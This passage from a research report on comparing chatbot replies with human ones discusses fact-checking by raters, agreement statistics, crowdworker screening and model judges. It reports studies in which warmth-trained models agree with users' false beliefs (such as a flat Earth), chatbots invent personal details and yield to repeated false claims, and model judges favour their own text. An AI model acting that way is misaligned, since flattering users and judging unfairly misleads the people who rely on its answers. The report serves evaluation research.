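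Nakamura and colleagues did not ask which reply people preferred, and their conversations were a series of factual questions. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) used Wizard of Wikipedia, which is closer to ordinary conversation. One model replied without retrieving any text, and the other eight retrieved Wikipedia text first. Researchers from their lab judged 100 replies from each model, with the human reply and the source text on screen. The table shows the model without retrieval and three of the models with it.

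| Model | Engaging | Contains some correct information | Contains a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 85.5% | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Turn, with retrieval | 85.0% | 94.0% | 21.0% |
| FiD-RAG, with retrieval | 78.0% | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| RAG-Sequence, with retrieval | 71.2% | 94.9% | 9.6% |

The model that was wrong most often was also the most engaging, by a small margin. Shuster and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't seem to make conversation worse, and attribute the lower engagement scores of some retrieval models to replies that stuck too closely to the retrieved text. The RAG-Turn result supports this, since that model was just as engaging as the one without retrieval and less than a third as likely to say something false. But judges asked only about engagement would have rated these two models the same. The judges could see the evidence and still found the false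 replies engaging, so better fact-checking wouldn't necessarily change their engagement ratings.

Their examples are real counterparts of the bee item. When someone calls the footballer Thierry Henry one of their all-time favourites and asks what the other person thinks, the human replies, "He was good. he is a retired French professional footballer." The model without retrieval agrees that Henry is a great player, then falsely adds that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. In a conversation about Elvis Presley, it says it loves all his albums and names "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, as its favourite. Someone who knows little about football could easily prefer the false reply about Henry, because it responds to the other person's enthusiasm and the human reply barely does.

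Few studies directly compare false chatbot replies with human ones. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT's and people's answers to programming questions. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. ChatGPT didn't win overall, so a pleasant style doesn't always make up for mistakes, at least among people who know something about the subject.

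### Replies with nothing to check

A reply can also win without making any claim that could be false. Suppose chatbot X had written, "Ooh, home-grown tomatoes! Nothing beats one warm off the vine. What will you make with yours?" A rater might well prefer this to the human's reply, even though it wouldn't help the gardener get any fruit.

Replies that need no fact-checking are common. In *Rome was built in 1776*, Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) collected 3,600 replies that versions of GPT-2 gave to conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. Crowdworkers judged 2,781 of them appropriate. Of these, 33% needed no checking because they were opinions, suggestions, questions, changes of subject or personal remarks. The share would probably be higher in ordinary small talk, because the people in Wizard of Wikipedia were trying to share information.

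Not all of these unverifiable replies are harmless. In one example, a model answering a question about cold winters says that it lives in the Arctic. Santhanam and colleagues count this as a personal remark because nobody can check where an anonymous person lives, but it is false when a language model says it. A rater who doesn't know the source has no reason to object, and may like the reply more for its personal touch.

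Many replies mix statements a rater can check with statements they can't. One reply, slightly shortened here, gives an opinion and then a fact: "I like Djokovic. He has played in the top ten." The passage its writer was given says only that Djokovic is one of tennis's "Big Four", so it doesn't support the claim about the top ten, even though the claim is true. Raters who see the passage need to know whether to judge the reply by the passage or by what is true.

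### Warm models make more mistakes

The false replies discussed so far were wrong for reasons unrelated to their tone, but recent work on language models suggests that training a model to be friendly can make it less accurate. Raters who reward warmth may therefore be choosing the model that makes more mistakes.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained each of five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on real chatbot conversations. They had rewritten the replies in these conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then tested the original and warmer models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

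| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for the question alone was below that. In one illustration, a user says they are feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work (2026) has a less extreme example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models explain that this is a hoax, but a warm one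 might call coughing "an interesting response".

Several checks suggest that the warmth caused the extra errors. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable. Their replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

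Developers can also make a model warm with instructions alone. In the 2025 preprint of the same work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, instructions had a weaker and less consistent effect than training. When users stated a false belief, errors still rose by up to 12 points in one model and 14 in another.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask anyone which replies they preferred, so their results don't show that the warm models' mistakes would win votes. The success of very cheerful replies on Chatbot Arena makes it plausible that they would. The models they tested are also well behind current ones, and developers may have since found ways to make models friendly without causing more mistakes.

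A friendly style can also make the same false statement more believable. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried a supposed health assistant that gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Those given a more conversational version found the information more credible. This experiment is closer to the bee item than the work on warm training is, because it varied how the chatbot presented false information instead of how often it made mistakes. But participants judged credibility, and someone can believe a message without preferring it to another.

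A chatbot may also come to agree with a user's mistake over several turns, which a comparison of single replies can't show. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study of seven models in which users repeatedly made the same false statement. One model affirmed it in 0.08% of its replies and another in 12.3%, and some models switched back and forth. Chatbots therefore don't inevitably give in to users. Researchers could detect the models that do by including contexts in which someone has already repeated a false belief several times.

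### Asking about truth separately

If the question leaves out truth, an obvious remedy is to ask about it. Wu and Aji tried this by asking judges about accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of overall quality. The table shows how often, calculated from the answers' Elo ratings, the judges would choose a 100-word answer with about three minor errors over a correct 50-word answer.

| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked which is more accurate |
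|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 28% |

Asking about accuracy separately made a large difference to GPT-4's ratings. It had preferred the longer answer overall but rated the shorter one as more accurate. The crowdworkers still rated the answer with errors as more accurate. They also gave short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equal accuracy scores, 963 and 955.

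The comparison isn't entirely fair to the crowdworkers. GPT-4 received each question in a separate request, whereas people answered all three on the same page, so finding an answer helpful could influence how accurate they judged it to be. Asking different people about accuracy might help a little, but raters who don't know the facts and don't look them up would still have to guess from how the answer sounds.

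Raters therefore need a way to say that they don't know. Shuster and colleagues let judges mark a reply as "unclear" when they couldn't decide whether it was false. In the bee item, "can't tell" is more useful than a guess because the researcher knows to have someone else check the reply. It is also clearer than a tie, which could mean that both replies are true, both contain errors or the rater doesn't know.

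### Judging in two stages

Santhanam and colleagues separated the judgements further. In the first stage, raters saw only the conversation and the reply, and scored from 1 to 5 how appropriate the reply was and how much it needed checking. Only replies that scored at least 3 on both questions went on to the second stage. There, raters also saw the source passage and judged whether the reply was accurate according to the passage (no, partly or completely) and whether it added information from elsewhere.

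This saves effort, since only 1,869 of the 3,600 replies needed the second stage. It also means raters judge a reply's appeal before they know whether the source supports it. The same approach would suit a side-by-side test, where raters would first choose between the replies about the bees, then read a short text on tomato pollination and mark any claims it contradicts.

Using two stages didn't make untrained raters reliable, however. In the second stage, the crowdworkers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.15 for accuracy and 0.21 for added information. Santhanam and colleagues then had three of their own annotators judge replies from a single model that had always received the right passage, and agreement rose to 0.80 and 0.86. This task was easier, because the crowdworkers' set included some irrelevant passages, but such a large improvement is probably also due in good part to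 the annotators.

The first stage can also miss false replies because it removes those that seem to need no checking, including a chatbot's claim to live in the Arctic. Researchers who care about invented personal details need a separate check by someone who knows which replies came from a chatbot.

### Showing raters the evidence

Another remedy is to show raters the evidence so they don't have to search for it. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of language models' answers to general questions from 1 to 5. Each person saw true answers, answers with minor errors and answers with major errors. Some saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results, and others had to run a search themselves.

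| Answer | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated true answers 0.32 points higher than answers with minor errors. The gap grew to 0.62 when results were on the screen and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Searching also made people more confident in their ratings and more willing to accept true answers, which is useful when a short, plain human reply is correct.

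The improvement is modest. About 91% of the sets of results contained a correct answer, yet people still rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale, even though they were thinking specifically about accuracy. The effect would probably be smaller if people were voting for the nicer message.

Evidence can also mislead. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching online made some people more likely to believe false news, because the results repeated it. Researchers who supply evidence should therefore choose and check it themselves. For the bee item, a gardening guide that explains self-pollination would be better than the top result of a search for "tomatoes bees".

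Raters may not use evidence that they have to open. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while others had a button that they could, or had to, click to verify it. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and when clicking was optional, nearly half did. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole drop in trust. A researcher can put the relevant passage next to the replies, so that raters don't have to open it, and ask them to mark the sentence that settles the question.

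Giving raters a guide to the facts changes what the test measures. Someone who has just read about tomato pollination may judge a reply differently from a gardener who receives it on their phone. To learn both which reply people prefer and whether they still prefer it when they know the facts, the researcher should have one group of raters vote without the guide and another with it.

### Expert checks and claim-by-claim scores

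Experts can check the facts while other raters vote on preference. The experts don't need to take part in every comparison, because a reply's accuracy doesn't depend on which reply it is compared with. A test with 200 conversations and two replies to each has 400 replies, which one person could check in a little over 13 hours at two minutes per reply.

An expert rater needs to know the subject or have time to research it. Wu and Aji's experts qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which doesn't guarantee knowledge of the subject in question. They penalised factual errors much more than crowdworkers did, but in the separate test of accuracy they still rated long answers with one minor error above short correct ones (1090 to 1040).

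A reply that contains several statements is hard to judge as a whole, so the expert can list its claims and check each one. Chatbot X makes two claims that matter. The first, that tomatoes can't set fruit without bees, is false. The second, that planting lavender will soon produce a crop, is at best misleading. The human also makes two, that tomatoes don't need bees and that shaking the stems helps, and both are true. The encouragement and the question about varieties don't count as claims.

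A chatbot scored by its share of true claims can raise its score without correcting anything. If chatbot X added that tomatoes are botanically fruits and originally came from South America, half of its four claims would be true, but the gardener would still plant lavender for no good reason. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the number of false claims or by marking which errors would affect what the person does next.

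Software can help find errors, but one overall accuracy figure isn't enough to judge it by, as results from 2021 show. Santhanam and colleagues trained a model to detect replies that a source passage didn't support. It recognised 99.8% of the supported replies but caught fewer than 5% of the unsupported ones. Models trained for related tasks caught 85% to 93% of the unsupported replies, but about two-thirds of the replies they flagged were supported. All of these models were small, and a current model with web access should do far better. Researchers still need to test any checker on both supported and unsupported replies before using it to replace a person.

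Once researchers have the checks, they can see how much false claims affected the vote. Suppose a chatbot competes with the human reply on 200 items, and 30 of its replies contain a false claim while none of the human ones do. It wins 102 of the 170 comparisons (60%) in which its reply is sound and 17 of the 30 (57%) in which its reply is wrong. Its errors lost it almost no votes, although the 57% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 30 replies. Its overall win rate is just under 60%, but it would be 51% if every false reply counted as a loss. Reporting both overall rates lets readers decide how much the errors matter.

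### The human reply as evidence

Raters can't rely on the human reply to check the chatbot's facts. In the bee item, the human contradicts chatbot X and is right, but raters in a blind test don't know which reply is the human one. Even if they did, they couldn't assume it was correct, because people often get facts about tomatoes wrong.

A human reply is good evidence when the question has a definite answer, the writer had a reliable source, and someone checked the answer. Nakamura and colleagues' dataset largely meets these conditions. The writers answered from Wikipedia text and tables, and the team compared the final answers with those in an existing collection of questions or reviewed them by hand. So raters could reasonably use the human answer to judge whether a model had given the right year.

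In open conversation, the human reply is less useful for spotting false claims in the chatbot's reply. The human's remark that Thierry Henry is French casts doubt on the claim about youth teams in England, but not on the birth year of 1931. In the conversation about Elvis, the human likes "Hounddog" and mentions a grandfather who heard Elvis sing it in Memphis. Nothing in that reply would help a rater notice that "Love Me Do" is a Beatles song.

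Treating human replies as correct without checking them can cause errors. When Santhanam and colleagues built the training data for their detector, they assumed that human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia agreed with the passages their writers had used, and labelled almost 69,000 of these replies as consistent. Dziri and colleagues later found that most of the human replies they sampled from this dataset went at least partly beyond the passage. The detector may have missed so many unsupported replies partly because it was trained on similar replies labelled as consistent.

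A correct reply can also go out of date. One of Shuster and colleagues' models said that Henry was the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the team collected its Wikipedia text but not when they wrote the paper. A human reply from 2018 may contain similar statements, which a rater checking them against today's web would mark as errors. Raters need to know when the conversation took place, or researchers should leave such items out.

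If the human reply is wrong, using it as the standard lowers the score of a better reply. Suppose the human had told the gardener that tomatoes need two plants of different varieties to pollinate each other, and the chatbot had correctly said to shake the stems. A rater who trusted the human would mark the chatbot down. Researchers should therefore check the human replies as carefully as the chatbot's, using a separate source for both.

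### Does truth matter in small talk?

One could object that all this checking is out of place in casual conversation, where people exaggerate, tease and embellish their stories. "I've killed every plant I've ever owned" is probably false, and nobody minds. Even in Wizard of Wikipedia, a third of the appropriate replies contained nothing to check. Finch and colleagues found that factual errors poorly predicted how highly students rated their conversations with chatbots, which suggests that people either didn't notice the errors or didn't care.

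The objection holds for jokes and harmless exaggeration, and a fact-checker who marks the claim about the plants as an error has missed the point. It is weaker when the other person might act on what they read. The gardener was only chatting, but could lose most of the season if a reply sends them off to buy lavender. A false reply can also do harm when someone mentions a headache, a noise in their car or a letter from the bank. The rater doesn't suffer these consequences, so an error that wouldn't bother the rater may still matter a great deal to the person who asked.

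It also matters whether raters would still prefer the false reply if they knew about the error. Researchers can test this by telling half the raters, before they vote, that tomatoes don't need bees. Suppose chatbot X wins 65% of the votes from uninformed raters and 20% from informed raters (both figures are invented). Most of its lead then came from raters not knowing that it was wrong. If it still won 60% among informed raters, they would have valued encouragement more than the advice, which is a real preference even if the gardener might not share it.

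## Who the raters are and how far they agree

Different groups of raters can reach different results on the same two replies. For example, gardeners and non-gardeners may vote differently on chatbot X's claim about bees. Raters within a group also disagree, and researchers need to know why before they can decide what to do about it.

### Kinds of rater

| Raters | Likely to notice | Likely to miss | Cost |
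|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Length, friendliness, replies that make no sense | Factual errors, in-jokes | Low per vote, but researchers may have to discard many votes |
| Students | Slang and tone familiar to their age group | What matters to other kinds of user | Modest, if the task is interesting enough to attract them |
| Trained annotators | Faults that the guidelines define | Qualities that the guidelines leave out | Time for practice and feedback |
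| Experts | Errors in their subject, typical chatbot habits | How an ordinary reader would react | High, and there are few of them |
| Real users | Whether a reply was what they wanted | Errors they have no way to check | Votes are often free, but someone has to run a working chatbot |

A low price per vote can be misleading if many of the votes are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 and still pay them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

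A different kind of rater may give different scores but a similar ranking. Amazon had customers and its own employees rate the chatbots in its first Alexa Prize competition. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, report that the employees' scores were 20% lower on average, but that the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93. They add that the correlation is hard to interpret because Amazon didn't say how many judgements it was based on.

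### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of replies, with no ties allowed.

| | Rater 2 chose the chatbot | Rater 2 chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose the chatbot | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 chose the human | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 70 pairs, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each rater chose the chatbot 60 times. If they had voted at random in those proportions, both would have chosen the chatbot in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the pairs and the human in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. They would have agreed on 52%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

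kappa = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha works in much the same way but can handle more than two raters and missing votes.

Kappa can be very low when nearly all the votes go the same way. If both raters had chosen the chatbot in 80 of 100 pairs and still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.06. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, people and a model judge gave exactly the same score to 86.7% of one system's replies, but kappa was 0.19 because people rated almost all of them highly. For another system, they matched on only 70%, yet kappa was 0.57.

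A low kappa also doesn't make a win rate unreliable. If every rater has a 60% chance of choosing the chatbot on every item, regardless of the replies, two raters will agree 52% of the time, so kappa is 0. But with 600 independent votes, the measured win rate would fall between 56% and 64% in about 95% of tests. Kappa measures whether raters choose the chatbot on the same items, and raters can prefer the chatbot overall even if they choose it on different items.

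In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding assistants in conversation, agreement between a model judge and people on how coherent the conversations were had a kappa of only 0.51. The judge still ranked two systems in the same order as people did in 84.3% of the comparisons where people's ratings differed significantly.

### Four groups judge four chatbots

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared how four groups judged the 400 conversations that the same team had collected for ABC-Eval. The groups were the 46 students who had chatted with the four bots, eight students who hadn't, 32 crowdworkers with good records, and three developers of a different chatbot. Raters scored conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and also compared pairs of conversations on each quality. The smaller groups didn't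 finish, and the developers covered only 177 conversations and 72 pairs.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality.

| Who is compared | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and outside students | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Developers and students who chatted | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Developers and crowdworkers | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Both groups of students | 0.28 | 0.32 |
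| Outside students and crowdworkers | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Students who chatted and crowdworkers | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Developers with each other | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Outside students with each other | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Crowdworkers with each other | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Agreement between groups was low, and neither format was clearly better. The developers' perfect agreement in the last column is based on only 11 pairs, and the outside students' negative figure is based on 19 pairs.

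Finch and colleagues then checked whether the groups would draw the same conclusions about the chatbots. They expressed the gap between each pair of chatbots as an effect size, which for ratings is the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. Among the groups other than the developers, effect sizes for ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2, while those for side-by-side choices varied more. The developers' effect sizes often differed from the other groups' by more than 0.4, especially for side-by-side choices.

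The developers agreed best with other groups on particular conversations but differed most from them on the chatbots themselves. Finch and colleagues suggest this is because the developers' judgements were more extreme when they disagreed with the others. The developers consistently found larger gaps between the chatbots than any other group did.

This doesn't explain why side-by-side choices were less stable than ratings. One possible reason is that a choice counts even a slight preference as a full win. If two groups have slightly different tastes, many close pairs could change winner, while average ratings would barely move. The two formats also used different formulas for effect size, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Even the two largest groups rated each chatbot only about 100 times, and at that size chance alone would produce differences of about 0.15. The ratings may be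 as stable as Finch and colleagues say, but the samples were too small to detect small differences between groups.

Finch and colleagues recommend ratings for their stability, and advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think. Their study used whole conversations and no human replies, so it doesn't show which format is best for a test like the allotment item. Their warning about developers probably still applies. For example, the half-point gap that Mehri and Eskenazi found between new and old human replies came from ratings by six dialogue researchers, and ordinary readers might see a smaller gap.

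### What low agreement means

Raters may disagree because some are careless, because they understand the question differently, because the replies are equally good, or because they have different tastes. Showing each rater a few pairs again some days later helps separate these causes, although some raters will remember their first answer. Raters who often change their answers are either careless or choosing between replies they like equally, while those who stick to their answers but disagree with others have different tastes or have read the question differently.

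Carelessness calls for screening. Careless raters contradict themselves even when one reply is plainly nonsense, and removing them should raise agreement.

Screening raters won't help if the question is vague. Their written reasons are a better guide to why they disagree. If one rater chose a reply because it was helpful and another chose the competing reply because it was funny, the researcher should decide which quality matters, or ask about each separately, and then run another pilot.

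Low agreement between raters is the right result when two replies are equally good. Raters need a tie option, and the researcher should report that the systems are close. More votes can show whether the systems differ slightly overall, but they won't make raters agree about each pair.

Differences in taste among raters are themselves a finding. A 50% win rate could mean that nobody has much of a preference, or that half the raters love a chatbot's joke and the other half think it unkind. Dropping raters who disagree with the majority would raise agreement but hide such a split. It is better to report votes by rater group and recruit raters who resemble the chatbot's intended users.

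Published figures often don't show why agreement is low. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), six people rated 12 practice conversations for medical training, with two people rating each. The intraclass correlation was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence. The researchers attribute this to the qualities being subjective. They may be right, but the correlation for fluency, for example, would also be low if the conversations were all about equally fluent, and 12 conversations are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

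### Screening raters

Researchers can screen raters before anyone votes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a typical set of requirements for annotators on Prolific, a recruitment website. They had to live in the United States or United Kingdom, speak English as their first language, have attended college, and have an approval rating of at least 95%. They also answered four test questions based on examples that earlier annotators had strongly agreed on. Such questions suit a task with right answers, but in a preference test they could exclude people with unusual tastes and so make agreement look better than it is.

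Attention checks catch people who stop reading once they have qualified. In a side-by-side test, the researcher can check attention by including a few pairs in which one reply belongs to a different conversation. Minimum times, like the 20 seconds that Wu and Aji imposed, discourage instant clicking but don't ensure that raters read. Capping each person's work limits the influence of one rater's taste. Subasic and colleagues capped each rater at 2,000 replies, out of about 153,000 judgements in total, so no rater could supply much more than 1%.

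Checks with obvious answers can push later votes towards the extremes, as Zhang and colleagues suspected in the DialoGPT evaluation. Their bad examples came from PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft chatbot that was also in the test, and may have taught raters to recognise its style as the wrong answer. The comparison with PersonalityChat is therefore the most doubtful. Raters preferred DialoGPT in 72% to 77% of judgements on the three questions and PersonalityChat in 19% to 20%.

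Practising on pairs with an obvious winner may also lead raters to expect one every time, which could help explain why only 4% to 10% of the DialoGPT judgements were neutral. Researchers can reduce both problems by training raters on some close pairs, telling them they can choose a tie, and taking the bad examples from a system that isn't in the test.

### How Ji and colleagues got repeatable results

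In 2022, Ji and colleagues set out to show that crowdworkers could judge open-domain chatbots reliably. An earlier competition, ConvAI2, had discarded its live ratings because many of the conversations were senseless or offensive, or did not follow the instructions.

Each worker had six conversations on topics of their choice, writing at least ten messages in each. Five were with ordinary chatbots and one with a deliberately damaged bot, in shuffled order. The damaged bot replied with random lines from its training data in which a program had replaced some words with words from other conversations. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun to talk to, consistent or repetitive.

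Ji and colleagues kept a worker's scores only if they were significantly lower for the damaged bot than for the others. Workers didn't have to agree with each other or with an answer chosen by the researchers. The check also catches workers who give everything a high score and would therefore pass a test made up only of good conversations. Ji and colleagues then adjusted for strict and lenient workers by subtracting each worker's average from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

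They ran the whole test twice with the same ten chatbots.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 249 | 248 |
| Passed the check | 173 (69.5%) | 139 (56.0%) |
| Minutes per conversation, those who passed | 6.53 | 6.87 |
| Minutes per conversation, those who failed | 7.04 | 7.58 |

The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. Individual workers who passed the check agreed less, with the correlation between two people who had talked to the same bots most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Agreement among workers who failed was close to random. They also took slightly longer on average, so a minimum time wouldn't have removed most of them.

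The two runs produced different rankings despite their correlation of 0.969. The same six chatbots came top both times, well ahead of the other four, and this gap accounts for much of the correlation. Within the top six, one chatbot moved from sixth place to fourth. About one in six conclusions about whether one chatbot was significantly better than another also changed. The results are therefore good evidence that screened crowdworkers can separate strong chatbots from weak ones, but a team comparing two similar systems should expect less certainty.

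The test also cost no more than $250 a run. Workers earned $0.99 for six conversations that took about 40 minutes in total, or roughly $1.50 an hour. A team that paid a reasonable wage would spend several times as much. The check may also have excluded some honest workers, since anyone who thought all these old chatbots were nearly as bad as the damaged one would have failed it. This should happen less often with today's chatbots.

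The idea adapts easily to a side-by-side test. The researcher adds some pairs in which a program has damaged one reply, for example by replacing four words of the chutney joke with words from another conversation. The researcher then checks whether each rater usually prefers the intact reply.

### Crowdworkers and machine-written text

People without training have long struggled to recognise machine-written text. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues showed people stories, news articles and recipes written either by a person or by GPT-3, and they guessed the source no better than chance. Quick training with instructions or examples raised accuracy to 55% at most. Current models are far better than GPT-3, so the task must be harder now. That difficulty makes it easier to hide which reply is human, but it also means that untrained raters' answers to "Which sounds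 more human?" show how they expect people to sound rather than who wrote the text.

Crowdworkers can also have a chatbot do the work for them. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that appeared to come from a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some. Nine of the surveyed researchers used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

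These estimates are for writing, not voting, so they most directly cast doubt on the human replies. If crowdworkers write those replies for a test, some may come from a chatbot. Suppose that a third do, and that chatbot X wins 60% of comparisons with real human replies but 50% with replies from other chatbots. Its measured win rate is then about 57%, and the error would be larger if the gap between those two win rates were wider. Researchers can avoid the problem by using replies that people wrote before chatbots were widely available, or by having people write under supervision.

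Raters have little reason to ask a chatbot for help when they vote on short replies, because clicking is quicker than copying the text. They are more tempted when they have to read long conversations or explain their choices. If they do use a chatbot, the judgments come from an unknown model instead of a person.

Prevention is difficult. Among researchers who had seen the problem and taken precautions, 68% had warned workers not to use language models, 61% had used attention checks and 32% had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may give workers the idea of using one, and cite evidence that answers from language models can pass standard quality checks.

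### Using model judges instead

Some teams now use model judges instead of human raters. In *System X* (2026), Gemma 4 31B compared a small model's replies with a dataset's reference replies. The reference won 94 of the 150 comparisons and lost 35, with 21 ties. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged a sample of the comparisons, and the two judges agreed 88.7% of the time when both named a winner. That doesn't show that people would agree with them, since two judges with the same bias would also agree often. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, argues that agreement between model judges is evidence of consistency and can't replace testing against users' own preferences.

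Model judges match people best when both follow detailed written criteria. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), six models marked spoken assistants' answers against such criteria, and their kappa with human markers ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models classifying texts from published studies agreed more with the human coders than did 165 crowdworkers, the cheapest human alternative.

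Results for conversation are more mixed. Zhang and Traum found very high correlations between people and model judges, but used only two human raters and 20 conversations. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score 50 samples from DailyDialog. Its scores correlated with people's at more than 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but at only about 0.35 for style and the speaker's intention. Subasic and colleagues found single model judges unreliable compared with their human raters, but combining several judges and other measures improved the correlation by about 30%.

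*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models as judges of conversations between strangers. The speakers had rated their own conversations afterwards, and the best correlation between a model's scores and theirs was 0.32. The models did no better on 200 phone calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. Human raters agreed with each other 84% of the time on who had handled the task better and 87% on who sounded more human. Choosing the shorter call gave the right answer 65% of the time on task handling and 60% on sounding human, and most of the models did no better than that. The largest model had about 30 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

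Model judges may rate almost everything highly. In *StoryMI* (2026), they gave uniformly high scores to computer-generated therapy conversations, while human experts varied more in their scores and rated some conversations notably lower for naturalness.

### Do model judges prefer model-written text?

A model judge is particularly risky for comparing chatbots with people, because it may be biased towards text written by models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-analyses an experiment in which five language models chose between product descriptions written by a person and by a model. The models chose GPT-4's description over the human one in 77% to 95% of comparisons, while people did so in 36%.

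In Fang, Liu and colleagues' *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), nine small models compared human and model summaries of about 100 words each. The judges rarely chose the human summary in both presentation orders. Most of them preferred the model's summary more strongly when its wording differed more from the human one, and chose by position more often when the wording was similar. The preference for model text could be stronger in open-domain dialogue, where good replies to the same message may share hardly any words, but Fang and colleagues tested only summaries.

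The preference isn't universal. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, ran a side-by-side test very similar to the one in this report's allotment example. At each of 23 turns in a negotiation exercise, participants saw a reply from the training company's script and one from a version of Llama 3, in random order, and chose the one that fitted better. Most people preferred the human reply at 20 of the 23 turns. The model's share of the votes ranged from 5% to 68% across turns.

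Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged each pair 50 times. Its preferences correlated with people's at 0.66, and it also preferred the human replies in three other exercises. The human replies were carefully written and the Llama model was small, so the better reply may have been fairly obvious. Gemini was less reliable when it scored replies one at a time without examples. Its overall quality scores correlated with people's at 0.63 for the human replies, but showed no correlation for Llama's. Showing Gemini six examples of human ratings largely fixed this.

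A model acting as judge may also favour its own text in particular. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that eight models, taken together, ranked their own medical conversations higher than outside judges did. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose replies from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The product experiment and two similar ones showed no clear effect. Across all three, a model's extra preference for its own text was about two points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Using a judge from another company removes this self-preference but not a preference that all the models share.

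A model judge that usually chooses the chatbot may be biased, or it may agree with people, who often prefer the chatbot too. Researchers need human votes on some of the same pairs to find out. If a chatbot wins 70% of 200 comparisons with human replies when a model judges them but 55% when people do, the model judge favours the chatbot by 15 points more than people do. If this gap is about the same for every chatbot in the test, the judge can still help rank them against each other, but people have to decide whether any of them beats the human replies.

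## From votes to a ranking

After the raters vote, the researcher has counts of wins, losses and ties, and wants to make a claim such as "people prefer chatbot X to the human reply". The same votes can lead to different claims depending on how the researcher analyzes them.

### What to do with ties

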